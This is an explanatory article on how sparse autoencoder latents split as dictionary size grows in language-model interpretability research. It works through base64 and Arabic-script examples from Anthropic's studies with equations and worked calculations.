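# Early observations of feature splitting as sparse autoencoder dictionaries grow

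## What a sparse autoencoder learns and how its size was varied

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to reconstruct the internal activity of a language model, using only a few of its many learned units at a time. They hope each unit stands for something a person can recognise, such as a script or a topic. Researchers choose how many units the autoencoder has. When they trained autoencoders of several sizes on one model, they noticed that a broad unit in a small autoencoder often had several narrower counterparts in a larger one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named this feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a single-layer language model from the AI company Anthropic. They suggested that autoencoders of different sizes show the same underlying features at different resolutions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and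 colleagues, May 2024) reported the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

Both papers call a learned unit a "feature". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for a property that the language model itself represents. The distinction matters because the dispute over splitting is largely about whether the narrower latents correspond to features of the model at all.

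### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer contains a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each number in the MLP's activation vector is the output of one artificial neuron. The obvious way to find out what such a layer represents is to collect the text on which each neuron fires.

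Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, or pattern across many neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, and measuring along one direction picks up traces of others. The overlap does little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text, because sparse features such as Korean text and HTTP requests seldom occur at the same token.

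Shi and colleagues work through a case in which two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0). If $h$ is 1, only $f_1$ is on, and if $h$ is −1, only $f_2$ is on. A decoder that takes the positive and negative parts of $h$ separately recovers both features exactly, except when both are on and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$, or once in ten thousand tokens if $p$ is 0.01. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Recovering these features from superposition therefore takes a nonlinear step, which works well only if the features are sparse.

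Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles, rotated by 45 degrees relative to the neurons, make both neurons polysemantic even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models with activations so sparse that superposition could not occur, and the neurons still mixed unrelated things. To explain why, they consider four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so the mixed neuron predicts better. This is a large part of why the Anthropic team stopped trying to build models with readable neurons and turned to decomposing the activations of ordinary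 models after training.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Take an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries, and an autoencoder with $m$ latents. In the 2023 design the encoder computes how strongly each latent fires:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

Here $W_e$ is an $m \times n$ matrix of learned encoder weights, $\mathbf{b}_e$ holds one learned bias per latent, and $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a learned vector of $n$ entries that shifts the data towards the origin. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result $\mathbf{f}$ has $m$ entries, and after training most of them are zero on any given token. The decoder then builds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the original vector:

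$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The columns $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the $n \times m$ matrix $W_d$ are the decoder vectors. Each is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires, in proportion to its activation $f_i$. Together they form the dictionary, and $m$ is the dictionary size, or width. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise

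$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x} \in X} \Big( \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_1 \Big)$$

where $X$ is the set of training vectors and $|X|$ their number. The term $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$ is the squared reconstruction error. The term $\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent activations, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its price. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could rebuild each vector in many different ways, with no pressure to use few latents. (In the 2023 code the squared error is an average over the $n$ entries while the penalty is a sum, which matters only for comparing values of $\lambda$.)

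Bricken and colleagues fix every decoder vector at length 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and change the penalty to $\lambda \sum_i f_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$, which penalizes each latent by the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. Both choices prevent training from making $f_i$ small and $\mathbf{d}_i$ long, which would bring the penalty close to zero without changing the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues also no longer subtract $\mathbf{b}_d$ in the encoder.

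The loss has no term for meaning, so people or language models label each latent afterwards by looking at the text on which it fires. The loss also does not depend on what the language model goes on to predict, so a latent's effect on those predictions can be used as a separate check on its label. Nor does the loss determine the dictionary size, $m$. As Shi and colleagues stress, the researcher chooses $m$, whereas the number of features in the model is unknown. Training a dictionary with a million latents is therefore not evidence that the model has a million features.

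### What earlier work had reported about size

Researchers had applied dictionary learning, the general name for finding such a set of directions, to transformers before Anthropic's study. Bricken and colleagues credit Yun and colleagues with applying it to a 12-layer transformer, using fewer directions than the space had dimensions. They also credit Sharkey and colleagues with using sparse autoencoders to find an overcomplete set, which has more directions than dimensions, in a one-layer transformer.

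The most direct evidence on size came from Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, in two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their dictionaries had between half and eight times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. To score a latent, they had one language model describe it from examples and another predict its activations from the description, then measured the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, while average scores were similar across all sizes, including dictionaries smaller than the stream.

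An average can stay level while every individual latent changes, so this result doesn't show whether latents split. The same paper does describe something close to splitting within a single dictionary. One latent fires almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, and two others fire on apostrophes in different settings, such as "we'll" and "don't".

Cunningham and colleagues also found a practical limit on dictionary size. When they trained on MLP layers, many latents never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough for automatic interpretation. Their encoder and decoder shared one set of weights, and more latents stayed active when they gave each its own weights, as in Anthropic's design.

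### The two Anthropic studies

| | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | one-layer transformer trained on 100 billion tokens | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed |
| Activations | MLP layer, 512 neurons | residual stream at the middle layer |
| Dictionary sizes | 512 to 131,072 latents | 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents |
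| L1 coefficient | the same across the main series of sizes | 5 |
| Example of a latent's name | A/1/2357 | 34M/31164353 |

The 2023 team chose a one-layer model partly because such a small model probably has fewer features, so a dictionary that took little compute to train might cover them. They trained each autoencoder on about 8 billion activation vectors. The main series of dictionaries runs from A/0 to A/5, and the splitting examples come mostly from the three smallest. A/0 has 512 latents (as many as there are neurons), A/1 has 4,096 and A/2 has 16,384. These runs share a transformer and an L1 coefficient, so they differ mainly in size. Dictionaries with more latents accounted for the model better. When the team replaced the MLP's activations with A/1's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to its predictions, compared with 94.5% for A/5.

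The Claude study is a less clean test of size. Templeton and colleagues set the number of training steps for the largest dictionary by estimating the best use of a fixed amount of compute, and they also tuned learning rates, so the three dictionaries may differ in training as well as width. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents in the two larger dictionaries never fired in testing, so the reported sizes overstate how many latents were in use. Anthropic did not publish the width of Claude's residual stream, so readers cannot calculate the number of latents per dimension or put the two studies on one scale. The L1 coefficients don't allow a comparison either, because the value of 5 is meaningful only relative to how the team rescaled Claude's activations.

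Each latent's identifier includes a label for its dictionary. In A/1/2357, "A" is the transformer (the team trained a second one, "B", from a different random start), "1" is the dictionary-learning run, and "2357" is the latent. In 34M/31164353, a latent that fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, "34M" is the dictionary's approximate size. The last number is only a position in a list, so latent 2357 in A/1 has no special connection to latent 2357 in A/2.

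### Matching latents across dictionaries

Researchers fix the number of latents before training and train each dictionary from scratch, so no latent divides in two. "Splitting" describes a comparison between two trained dictionaries. A researcher takes a latent in the smaller one, the parent, and looks for latents in the larger one, the children, that cover the same subject matter. Templeton and colleagues expect the children to be geometrically close to the parent, related to it in meaning, and more specific.

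A small invented example shows why training might produce such a family. Suppose some kind of text produces only two activation vectors, (12, 5) and (12, −5), equally often, and suppose the biases are zero and $\lambda$ is 2. A dictionary with one latent available for this text gets the lowest loss with the decoder vector (1, 0). The latent fires at 11 on both inputs (the penalty pulls it slightly below 12), which leaves a squared error of 26 and a penalty of 22, for a loss of 48. With two latents available, one decoder vector can point along each activation vector. Each child latent then fires at 12 on its own input and doesn't fire on the other. The squared error falls to 1 and the penalty is 24, for a loss of 25.

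The dictionary could instead keep the parent and add two narrow latents for the difference, pointing along (0, 1) and (0, −1). That takes three latents, and the loss is 32, because two latents fire on every input and the L1 penalty applies to both. In this example, the penalty makes the loss lower when the parent is replaced outright.

The encoder must separate the children more sharply than the decoder does, so that they don't fire on each other's inputs. Encoder weights of (0.5, 1.2) and (0.5, −1.2) achieve this here, and they point much further apart than the two decoder vectors. Bricken and colleagues observed the same effect, though weaker, among closely related latents in their dictionaries.

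One way to find such families is to compare decoder vectors by cosine similarity:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the example, the parent has a similarity of 0.92 with each child, and the children have a similarity of 0.70 with each other. Templeton and colleagues used this measure to explore which latents lie near a given latent. Bricken and colleagues plotted the decoder vectors of A/0, A/1 and A/2 with UMAP, which places similar vectors near one another on a flat map, and found that related latents formed tight clusters.

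*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matches each latent in the larger dictionary to the most similar latent in the smaller one. Because a closest match always exists, this rule gives every latent a parent, even when the two are unrelated. The paper reports that some latents recur almost unchanged from one size to the next, but others have little in common with their closest match, either in meaning or in when they fire.

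Another approach compares the tokens on which two latents fire. For the latents in technical writing, Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between two latents' activations over only the tokens where one fires, then over only the tokens where the other fires, and kept the larger value. They called this masked cosine similarity and linked two latents if it exceeded about 0.4.

The masking can keep rare children from being missed. Suppose a parent fires on 100 tokens, one child on 90 of those and another child on the remaining 10, each with constant strength. Ordinary cosine similarity over all the tokens is 0.95 for the common child and 0.32 for the rare one, which is below the cut-off. Over only the tokens where the child fires, both score 1. But a latent that fires steadily on nearly all text would also score close to 1 with both children, since it is active wherever they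 are. The measure detects containment, so someone still has to judge whether two latents are related in any interesting sense. The team chose the cut-off only to get a graph small enough to draw that still showed some of the richness of the splitting.

Bricken and colleagues made some matches by reading examples. They found the narrower latents for the letter P by hand, and they compared the texts and predictions of individual latents to work out how one latent for base64 strings (binary data written as text) relates to three in the next dictionary. This method can catch relations that a similarity score misses, but it doesn't show how many other latents would not have split as neatly.

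A later method, introduced in *A is for Absorption* (2024), does not need the small dictionary. It trains a simple classifier to predict a property labelled in advance, such as whether a token begins with the letter L, from $k$ latents. If adding one more latent clearly improves the classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), the property is probably split between latents, for instance one for capital "L" and one for lower-case "l". This is stronger evidence than a nearest-neighbour match, but the method only works for properties someone has thought to label.

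Two dictionaries can differ for reasons other than size. Bricken and colleagues compared A/1 with B/1, a dictionary of the same size trained on the second transformer, by matching each latent to the one whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must come from differences between the two transformers, and the team suggests that some may come from different ways of splitting the same features. So when a latent in A/0 has only a loose match in A/1, the larger dictionary may have split it into more specific latents, or a second training run may have split the same features differently.

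## One base64 latent becomes three

Base64 is a way of writing binary data, such as an image or an encryption key, as printable characters for systems that accept only text. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the procedure. An encoder takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one character. Capital letters stand for the values 0 to 25, lower-case letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, and "+" and "/" for 62 and 63. For example, "foobar" becomes "Zm9vYmFy".

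Compressed or encrypted data looks close to random in base64, so a language model can't do much better than recognise the string as base64 and spread its predictions over the tokens that are common in such strings. A single latent might seem enough for that, and Bricken and colleagues found only one in A/0, the dictionary with 512 latents. This latent, A/0/45, seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. It raises the probability of tokens such as Qg and zA, which are plausible base64 themselves, so if the model generates one, the latent fires again.

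In A/1, which has 4,096 latents, three latents fire on base64 text. A/1/2357 fires mostly on letters and A/1/2364 mostly on digits, while A/1/1544 fires on some strings and not others, with no obvious rule at first. All three predict plausible base64 tokens, such as zf, mF and Gp. The team lists this among the results that first looked like bugs, because the method seemed to have learned the same thing three times. They explain that each latent picks out a different part of base64 text.

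### Why digits get their own latent

The explanation for the digit latent starts with the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the language model reads it. This tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging characters that often occur side by side, such as two digits. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a string containing Bq89mp, which the tokenizer would cut into Bq, 89 and mp. It would never separate the 8 from the 9. A single-digit token is therefore evidence that the next token is not another digit, even if the underlying data is random.

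A rough calculation shows how much this is worth. Suppose the next token is a single character, drawn at random from the 64. It is a digit with probability 10/64, or about 16%. Ruling out the digits raises the probability of each remaining character from 1/64 to 1/54, which improves the prediction by $\log_2(64/54)$, about 0.25 bits. That is a small gain, but random text offers few others. (The real rule is slightly looser, since a tokenizer that merges "9m" before it merges "89" would cut "89m" into 8 and 9m.)

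To see whether the transformer uses this, the team compared the two latents' logit weights, which measure how much an active latent raises or lowers the model's score for each possible next token. The letter and digit latents favour largely the same tokens, but the digit latent has much lower weights for digits, as the tokenizer explanation predicts.

The match counts for more because the autoencoder never saw the model's predictions during training. In a one-layer transformer, the logit weights $\mathbf{v}_i$ of a latent follow almost directly from its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$:

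$$\mathbf{v}_i = \mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\, W_{\text{down}}\,\pi\,L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ holds the output weights of the MLP layer, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ converts the result into a score for every token. $\pi$ and $L$ approximate a normalisation step by removing the mean and rescaling. These matrices all belong to the transformer and are the same for every latent, so if two latents have different logit weights, their decoder vectors must differ too. The autoencoder learned those vectors to reconstruct the MLP's activations, which suggests that the activations differ on lone digits in a way that makes another digit less likely. The digit split therefore seems to reflect a distinction already present in the transformer.

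The evidence lacks a direct intervention. Shi and colleagues reserve the strongest claims about a feature for cases where researchers have changed it and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. Here that would mean switching off A/1/2364 on lone digits and checking whether the model then assigns a higher probability to a second digit. Bricken and colleagues provide ablation results (the effect of setting a latent to zero) for every latent in an online interface, but their argument about digits relies on the logit weights. In a one-layer model, ablation results and logit weights should mostly agree.

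### Strings that encode readable text

The clue to the third latent was the token ICAgICAg, to which it responds particularly strongly. A space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces make 24 bits, which base64 splits into 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000, or 8, 2, 0 and 32. These numbers correspond to the characters I, C, A and g, so ICAgICAg encodes six spaces. Long runs of spaces are common in computer code, which uses them for indentation.

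The team then tried decoding the examples on which each of the three latents fires most strongly. The examples for A/1/1544 contained stretches that decode to ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation. None of the top examples for the other two latents did, so A/1/1544 seems to respond to base64 that encodes readable text.

A one-layer transformer would not have to decode anything to make this distinction. Josefsson warns that base64 leaves encoded text with "a characteristic probability distribution", which can help a codebreaker. Part of this pattern comes from the limited range of printable ASCII characters, which have byte values from 32 to 126. The first base64 character in each group of four carries the top six bits of a byte, so for readable text it must have a value from 8 to 31, which means a capital letter from I to Z or a lower-case letter from a to f.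 For random data it could be any of the 64 characters. Regularities like this, along with frequent tokens such as ICAgICAg, could be enough to tell the two kinds of string apart. Bricken and colleagues don't establish which cues the transformer uses.

Some of the decoded text could be due to chance. Base64 decodes only in complete groups of four characters, and an excerpt may begin in the middle of a group, so for each example the team chose the substring that decoded to the most printable characters. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable, so a random group of four base64 characters decodes to three printable characters about 5% of the time. Trying several starting points will therefore often produce a short printable run by chance. But three consecutive random groups are all printable only about once in 7,500 tries, and the team found nothing when they ran the same search on the top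 examples of the other two latents, so chance is unlikely to explain the contrast.

A more serious limit is that the evidence comes from the strongest activations. The same paper warns elsewhere that many neurons seem to have a single meaning until someone examines their weaker activations. For A/1/1544, it doesn't report how often the weaker activations fall on encoded text, or how much encoded text fails to activate the latent.

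A control experiment in the paper, in which the team shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a dictionary on the result, gives another reason for caution. Many of the latents fired on single tokens, but some fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code. Dictionary learning can evidently divide up a context even when the model has learned nothing about it. This is less of a concern for the digit latent, because it has a distinctive effect on the model's predictions. The paper compares logit weights in this way only for the letter and digit latents, so the ASCII interpretation is plausible but has less evidence to support it.

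### Both explanations applied to one string

The encoded form of "foobar", Zm9vYmFy, shows how the two explanations interact. Suppose the tokenizer splits it into Zm, 9, v and YmFy. This tokenization is invented, and the example also assumes that the latents respond to such a short string. The digit latent, A/1/2364, should fire on the 9 and lower the scores of other digits, which fits because the next token is a letter. The string also decodes to readable text, so it is the kind of string A/1/1544 responds to. Both four-character groups, Zm9v and YmFy, begin with a character in the expected range.

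Another of Josefsson's examples, FPucA9l+, also has a single 9 between letters. If the tokenizer leaves the 9 as a separate token, the digit latent should fire here too. But the string decodes to six bytes, and only the last is a printable character, so A/1/1544 should not fire. The string's two groups begin with F and A, both outside the range for readable text.

The digit rule depends on the current token, while the ASCII rule depends on the surrounding string, so a token can fit two descriptions. The letters in Zm9vYmFy, for example, fit those of both A/1/2357 and A/1/1544. Either both latents fire on these letters, or only the ASCII latent does. The decoding results suggest the second, at least for strong activations, since none of the letter latent's top examples encoded text. Later researchers called such a gap in a general latent "feature absorption".

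### How completely the three replace the one

Bricken and colleagues showed the activations of A/0/45 beside those of the three A/1 latents and concluded that the three together seem to cover the same tokens. This is good evidence that coverage of these tokens carried over from one dictionary to the next, but they did not report what share of A/0/45's tokens the three latents cover.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, a paper from 2026, offers a formal model that suggests how to calculate one. In the model set out by *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), a parent latent has decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$ and activation $z$. Every child keeps the same decoder vector and takes over the parent's activation on its own set of inputs $A_i$:

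$$h_i = z\,\mathbf{1}_{A_i}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{A_i}$ is 1 on inputs in the set and 0 elsewhere. The sets don't overlap, and together they include every input. It follows that the children's average squared activations, which the paper calls energies, add up to the parent's:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[z^2\,\mathbf{1}_{A_i}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[z^2\big]$$

Suppose a parent fires with strength 2 on 100 tokens, for a total energy of 400. Three children that take over 80, 15 and 5 of those tokens at the same strength have energies of 320, 60 and 20, which also sum to 400. If the third child were missing, the total would be 380, leaving 5% of the parent's energy unaccounted for. A total above 400 would suggest that the children overlap or activate more strongly. For real latents, one would also have to check individual tokens, because gaps and overlaps can cancel in the sum.

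The base64 family probably departs from this model in two ways. The letter and ASCII latents may overlap, as the "foobar" example shows, and the decoder vectors can't all be identical, because their logit weights differ. The difference in decoder vectors helps explain why the split happens. If every child had the parent's decoder vector, one child would fire exactly as strongly as the parent had, so the reconstruction and the L1 penalty would be unchanged on every input. Training would gain nothing from the split, unlike in the earlier example with two activation vectors, where the children's decoder vectors differed.

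The three base64 latents in A/1 have similar decoder vectors, which makes sense because they predict mostly the same tokens. Their encoder vectors differ somewhat more in direction, as with other closely related latents, though Bricken and colleagues don't give the angles.

A latent can make a new distinction even if its decoder vector is similar to an earlier latent's, which matters for methods that sort latents by direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls a latent in a larger dictionary "novel" if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one is below a threshold, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise. The base64 latents from the different dictionaries cluster together on Bricken and colleagues' map of decoder vectors, so A/1/1544 would probably count as a reconstruction latent. But if the ASCII interpretation is right, A/1/1544 separates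 encoded text from other data, which A/0/45 did not.

Bricken and colleagues say that A/2, with 16,384 latents, has many more base64 latents than A/1, but they do not count them or describe how base64 text is divided among them. Some might respond to particular kinds of encoded file, and others to particular tokens. The team conjectures that larger dictionaries come closer to a set of "true features". If so, each of these latents should have its own explanation, as the digit latent does. For base64, the team gives such explanations only for the split from one latent to three.

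### Measurements of the letter latent

Of the three, Bricken and colleagues examined A/1/2357 in most detail. To test it against something other than their own reading of examples, they computed a base64 score for each string $s$:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{base64})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is calculated as if base64 were random, with each character contributing a factor of 1/64 if it belongs to the base64 alphabet and $10^{-10}$ if it doesn't. The denominator is the product of the ordinary frequencies of the string's tokens. Each token's score is the highest score among the strings that end at that token.

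Suppose, for illustration, that the token "zf" makes up one in a million tokens of ordinary text and "the" makes up 3%. Under the base64 assumption, "zf" has a probability of 1/4,096, which is about 244 times its ordinary frequency, so its score is positive. The word "the" also consists entirely of base64 characters, but its probability under base64 is 1/262,144. That makes it nearly 8,000 times less likely than in ordinary text, so its score is negative.

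The correlation between this score and the activity of A/1/2357 is only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to the score, which they consider too broad. Hexadecimal strings, for example, use only the digits and the letters A to F. All of those are base64 characters, and the strings are unusual enough in ordinary text to score highly, but a separate latent, A/1/3817, handles them. (A/0 already had its own hexadecimal latent, A/0/119, so this distinction is older than the base64 split.)

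The split should also lower the correlation. A/1/2357 does not fire on lone digits and may be weak on encoded text, so even a perfect base64 detector would differ from it on those tokens. A latent for DNA sequences, the only one in A/1 for its context, has a correlation of 0.8 with a comparable score, but the two scores differ in quality, so this is only suggestive. The paper gives the correlation with the base64 score only for A/1/2357. Measuring it for A/0/45, or for the three A/1 latents combined, would help separate the effect of the split from errors in the score.

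The letter latent also appears in B/1, the dictionary from the second transformer. Its match there, B/1/2165, has a correlation of 0.85 with it (the median for such matches is 0.72), so the letter latent is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The paper doesn't report matches for the digit and ASCII latents, so it's unclear whether B/1 divides base64 in the same three ways.

Bricken and colleagues also recall finding a single base64 neuron in the models from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Those transformers used a different activation function, designed to make individual neurons easier to interpret. A general base64 category therefore appears in more than one kind of model, though this is a weaker finding than a recurring split would be.

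No neuron in the ordinary transformer is equivalent to A/1/2357. The closest match has a correlation of 0.18 with it. That neuron responds to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses, and it most strongly promotes tokens such as filename endings.

### Later base64 latents

No later study appears to have traced base64 latents across dictionary sizes. The example is well known, but the evidence for it has changed little since October 2023.

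Two reproductions of the wider study leave the question open. In a comment published with the original paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports that its core results held up in another one-layer model. His examples include latents for title case and the phrase "and I", but none for base64. In the code repository *sparse-dictionary-learning*, the developer shehper trained a one-layer transformer on web text and a single dictionary of 4,096 latents on its activations. The published highlights include latents for French, Hebrew and programming code but not base64, though the dictionary may have contained one that wasn't listed. The project could not have tested splitting anyway, because it used only one dictionary size.

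Base64 latents also appear in much larger models. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, lists one labelled "base64 and hex strings" from a dictionary of about 65,000 latents at layer 31 of Google's Gemma 3 27B, and another labelled "Base64 encoded strings" from a dictionary of about 262,000 latents at layer 16. The label from the larger dictionary is narrower, but this is weak evidence about the effect of dictionary size because the two dictionaries describe different layers and a language model wrote the labels.

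Searching by label also brings up latents that seem to respond to text about base64 rather than to encoded strings. One Neuronpedia entry for Gemma 2 27B has the label "base64 encoding", but the tokens it promotes include "Sixty", "6" and "encoder". These fit a discussion of base64, where "6" could continue the name, much better than an encoded string. A latent in Llama 3.1 8B has the Neuronpedia label "references to base64 encoding", which also suggests text about the format.

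Re-examining this properly would mean training dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer and tracking which latents fire on the same base64 strings in each. One could also test the tokenizer explanation with a language model whose tokenizer never merges digits. In such a model, a single-digit token would carry no information about whether another digit follows, so we wouldn't expect a latent for digits in base64 to suppress digits as the next token.

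## Latents for Arabic, Hebrew and other languages

For base64, Bricken and colleagues identify one latent in A/0 and three in A/1 that cover the same text. They present Arabic script as another case of splitting, but they describe a group of Arabic latents in A/1 without naming the latent or latents in A/0 that the group replaced.

The main latent in the group, A/1/3450, fires on text in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and possibly other languages that use Arabic script. A program can easily recognise this script because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic characters in a few fixed ranges. The team scored each token for Arabic script much as they had for base64. By this measure, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 fires, so it is more than 600 times as common there. The share rises as the latent fires more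 strongly, from 25% when it barely fires to 98% when its activation is above 5.

The team also set this latent to zero throughout a short Arabic passage, and the transformer then predicted the Arabic tokens less well and a full stop slightly better. The argument about base64 digits did not include a test like this. The second transformer's dictionary, B/1, contains a closely matching latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

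A/1/3450 doesn't fire on all Arabic text, however. Over 40 million tokens, its activations have a correlation of 0.74 with the script score (reduced to yes or no). If the latent were simply on or off, its correlation with a category as rare as this would be roughly

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

where precision is the share of the latent's tokens that are Arabic, and recall is the share of Arabic tokens on which it fires. With a precision of 0.81, a correlation of 0.74 would mean a recall of about 0.68. Real activations vary in strength, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the main latent misses a substantial part of the script.

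Other latents fire in some of these gaps. In the random examples the team inspected, A/1/3450 did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and A/1/3134 fired on exactly those five. This resembles what later researchers called absorption, although we can't tell from A/1 alone whether an earlier, broader latent covered the prefix. Another latent, A/1/3399, fires in a gap that has more to do with how computers store Arabic than with the language itself.

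### How one character becomes two tokens

Most text on the internet uses UTF-8, which stores each Unicode character as one to four bytes. Programmers write a byte as two hexadecimal digits, such as D8. Basic Latin letters take one byte each (*MYTE*, 2024). Longer codes start with a leading byte between C2 and F4, followed by continuation bytes between 80 and BF. Many Arabic and Hebrew characters take two bytes, while Tamil and Chinese characters generally take three (*Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, 2026).

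Bricken and colleagues give the example of the Arabic letter ث, which is 062B in Unicode, or 11000101011 in binary. UTF-8 puts the first five bits after the marker 110 and the other six after the marker 10. This gives 11011000 10101011, or D8 AB in hexadecimal. The tokenizer has single tokens for the most common non-Latin characters, but it splits this one into two tokens, D8 and AB.

The two halves require different predictions. After D8 the character is unfinished, so a continuation byte must follow. After AB the character is complete, and the next token could be another letter, a new leading byte or a space. A latent has only one decoder vector, so a single latent that fired on both halves would promote the same next tokens after each, whereas two latents can promote different ones. A/1/3399 fires on the first token of a split character, and A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last. A/1/3450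 also raises the scores of D8 and D9, which begin many Arabic characters.

The second byte of an Arabic or Hebrew letter doesn't identify the script. As *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (2026) notes, the continuation bytes of all multi-byte characters come from the same set of 64. AB, for instance, can be the second byte of an Arabic letter, but it is also the second byte of the French quotation mark « (C2 AB). The transformer therefore has to use the tokens before AB to treat it as Arabic.

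Hebrew has a similar pair. A/1/416 is the main latent, and A/1/1016 fires on D7, the leading byte of most characters in the basic Hebrew block, and predicts the bytes that complete them. The correlation between A/1/416 and a Hebrew script score is only 0.55. The team suggests this is partly because A/1/1016 covers D7. If the tokenizer split every Hebrew character in two, even a latent that fired perfectly on the second halves would have a recall of 0.5 and a correlation of only about 0.71. The score also leaves out spaces and punctuation, on which A/1/416 sometimes fires strongly, and this lowers the correlation too. A/1/416 has a close match in B/1, with a correlation of 0.92, so its low correlation with the score doesn't mean that it is unreliable.

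The same division is simpler in Tamil. The character ண is the bytes E0 AE A3, which the tokenizer splits into two tokens, E0 AE and A3. The last byte can distinguish 64 characters and the Tamil block has 128 positions, so the first token is either E0 AE or E0 AF. One latent fires on these first tokens and predicts a second token. Another fires on the second tokens and predicts the first token of the next character.

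Chinese is less regular because many common characters have their own tokens, while the tokenizer splits others. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* counts six possible leading bytes for Chinese and one for Tamil. The same tokens can follow a complete Chinese character or the second half of a split one, and Bricken and colleagues found one latent that fires on both. Another latent fires only on the first halves.

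### Groups of latents and splits between dictionaries

A/0, the smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, already has two latents each for Tamil and Chinese, so finding several latents for a script in a larger dictionary doesn't show that one latent split. Bricken and colleagues don't distinguish between a script having several latents and one latent splitting. They introduce feature splitting by pointing to the groups of base64 and Arabic latents in A/1, then say that such groups grow as the dictionary does. They support this with counts for base64, but not for Arabic.

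The Arabic group could have arisen in several ways. A/0 might have had one Arabic latent that was later replaced by several, as with base64. It might already have had a pair for first and second halves, as with Tamil. Or it might have had no latent specific to Arabic, and covered the script with one that also fired on other languages. The last possibility is plausible because the neuron whose activity best matches A/1/3450 responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The same neuron is also the closest match for the Hebrew latent. Only the first possibility would be feature splitting in the sense of the base64 example.

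The main evidence linking the Arabic latents across dictionary sizes is the team's UMAP plot of decoder vectors from A/0, A/1 and A/2, where Arabic latents form a cluster, as base64 latents do. This is good evidence that related latents have similar decoder vectors. Splitting should produce such a cluster, but so would separately trained dictionaries that each learned a few Arabic latents. The plot also omits which tokens each latent fires on, so it can't show that particular A/1 latents fire on the same tokens as one A/0 latent. The team compared activations directly for base64 but describes no such comparison for Arabic.

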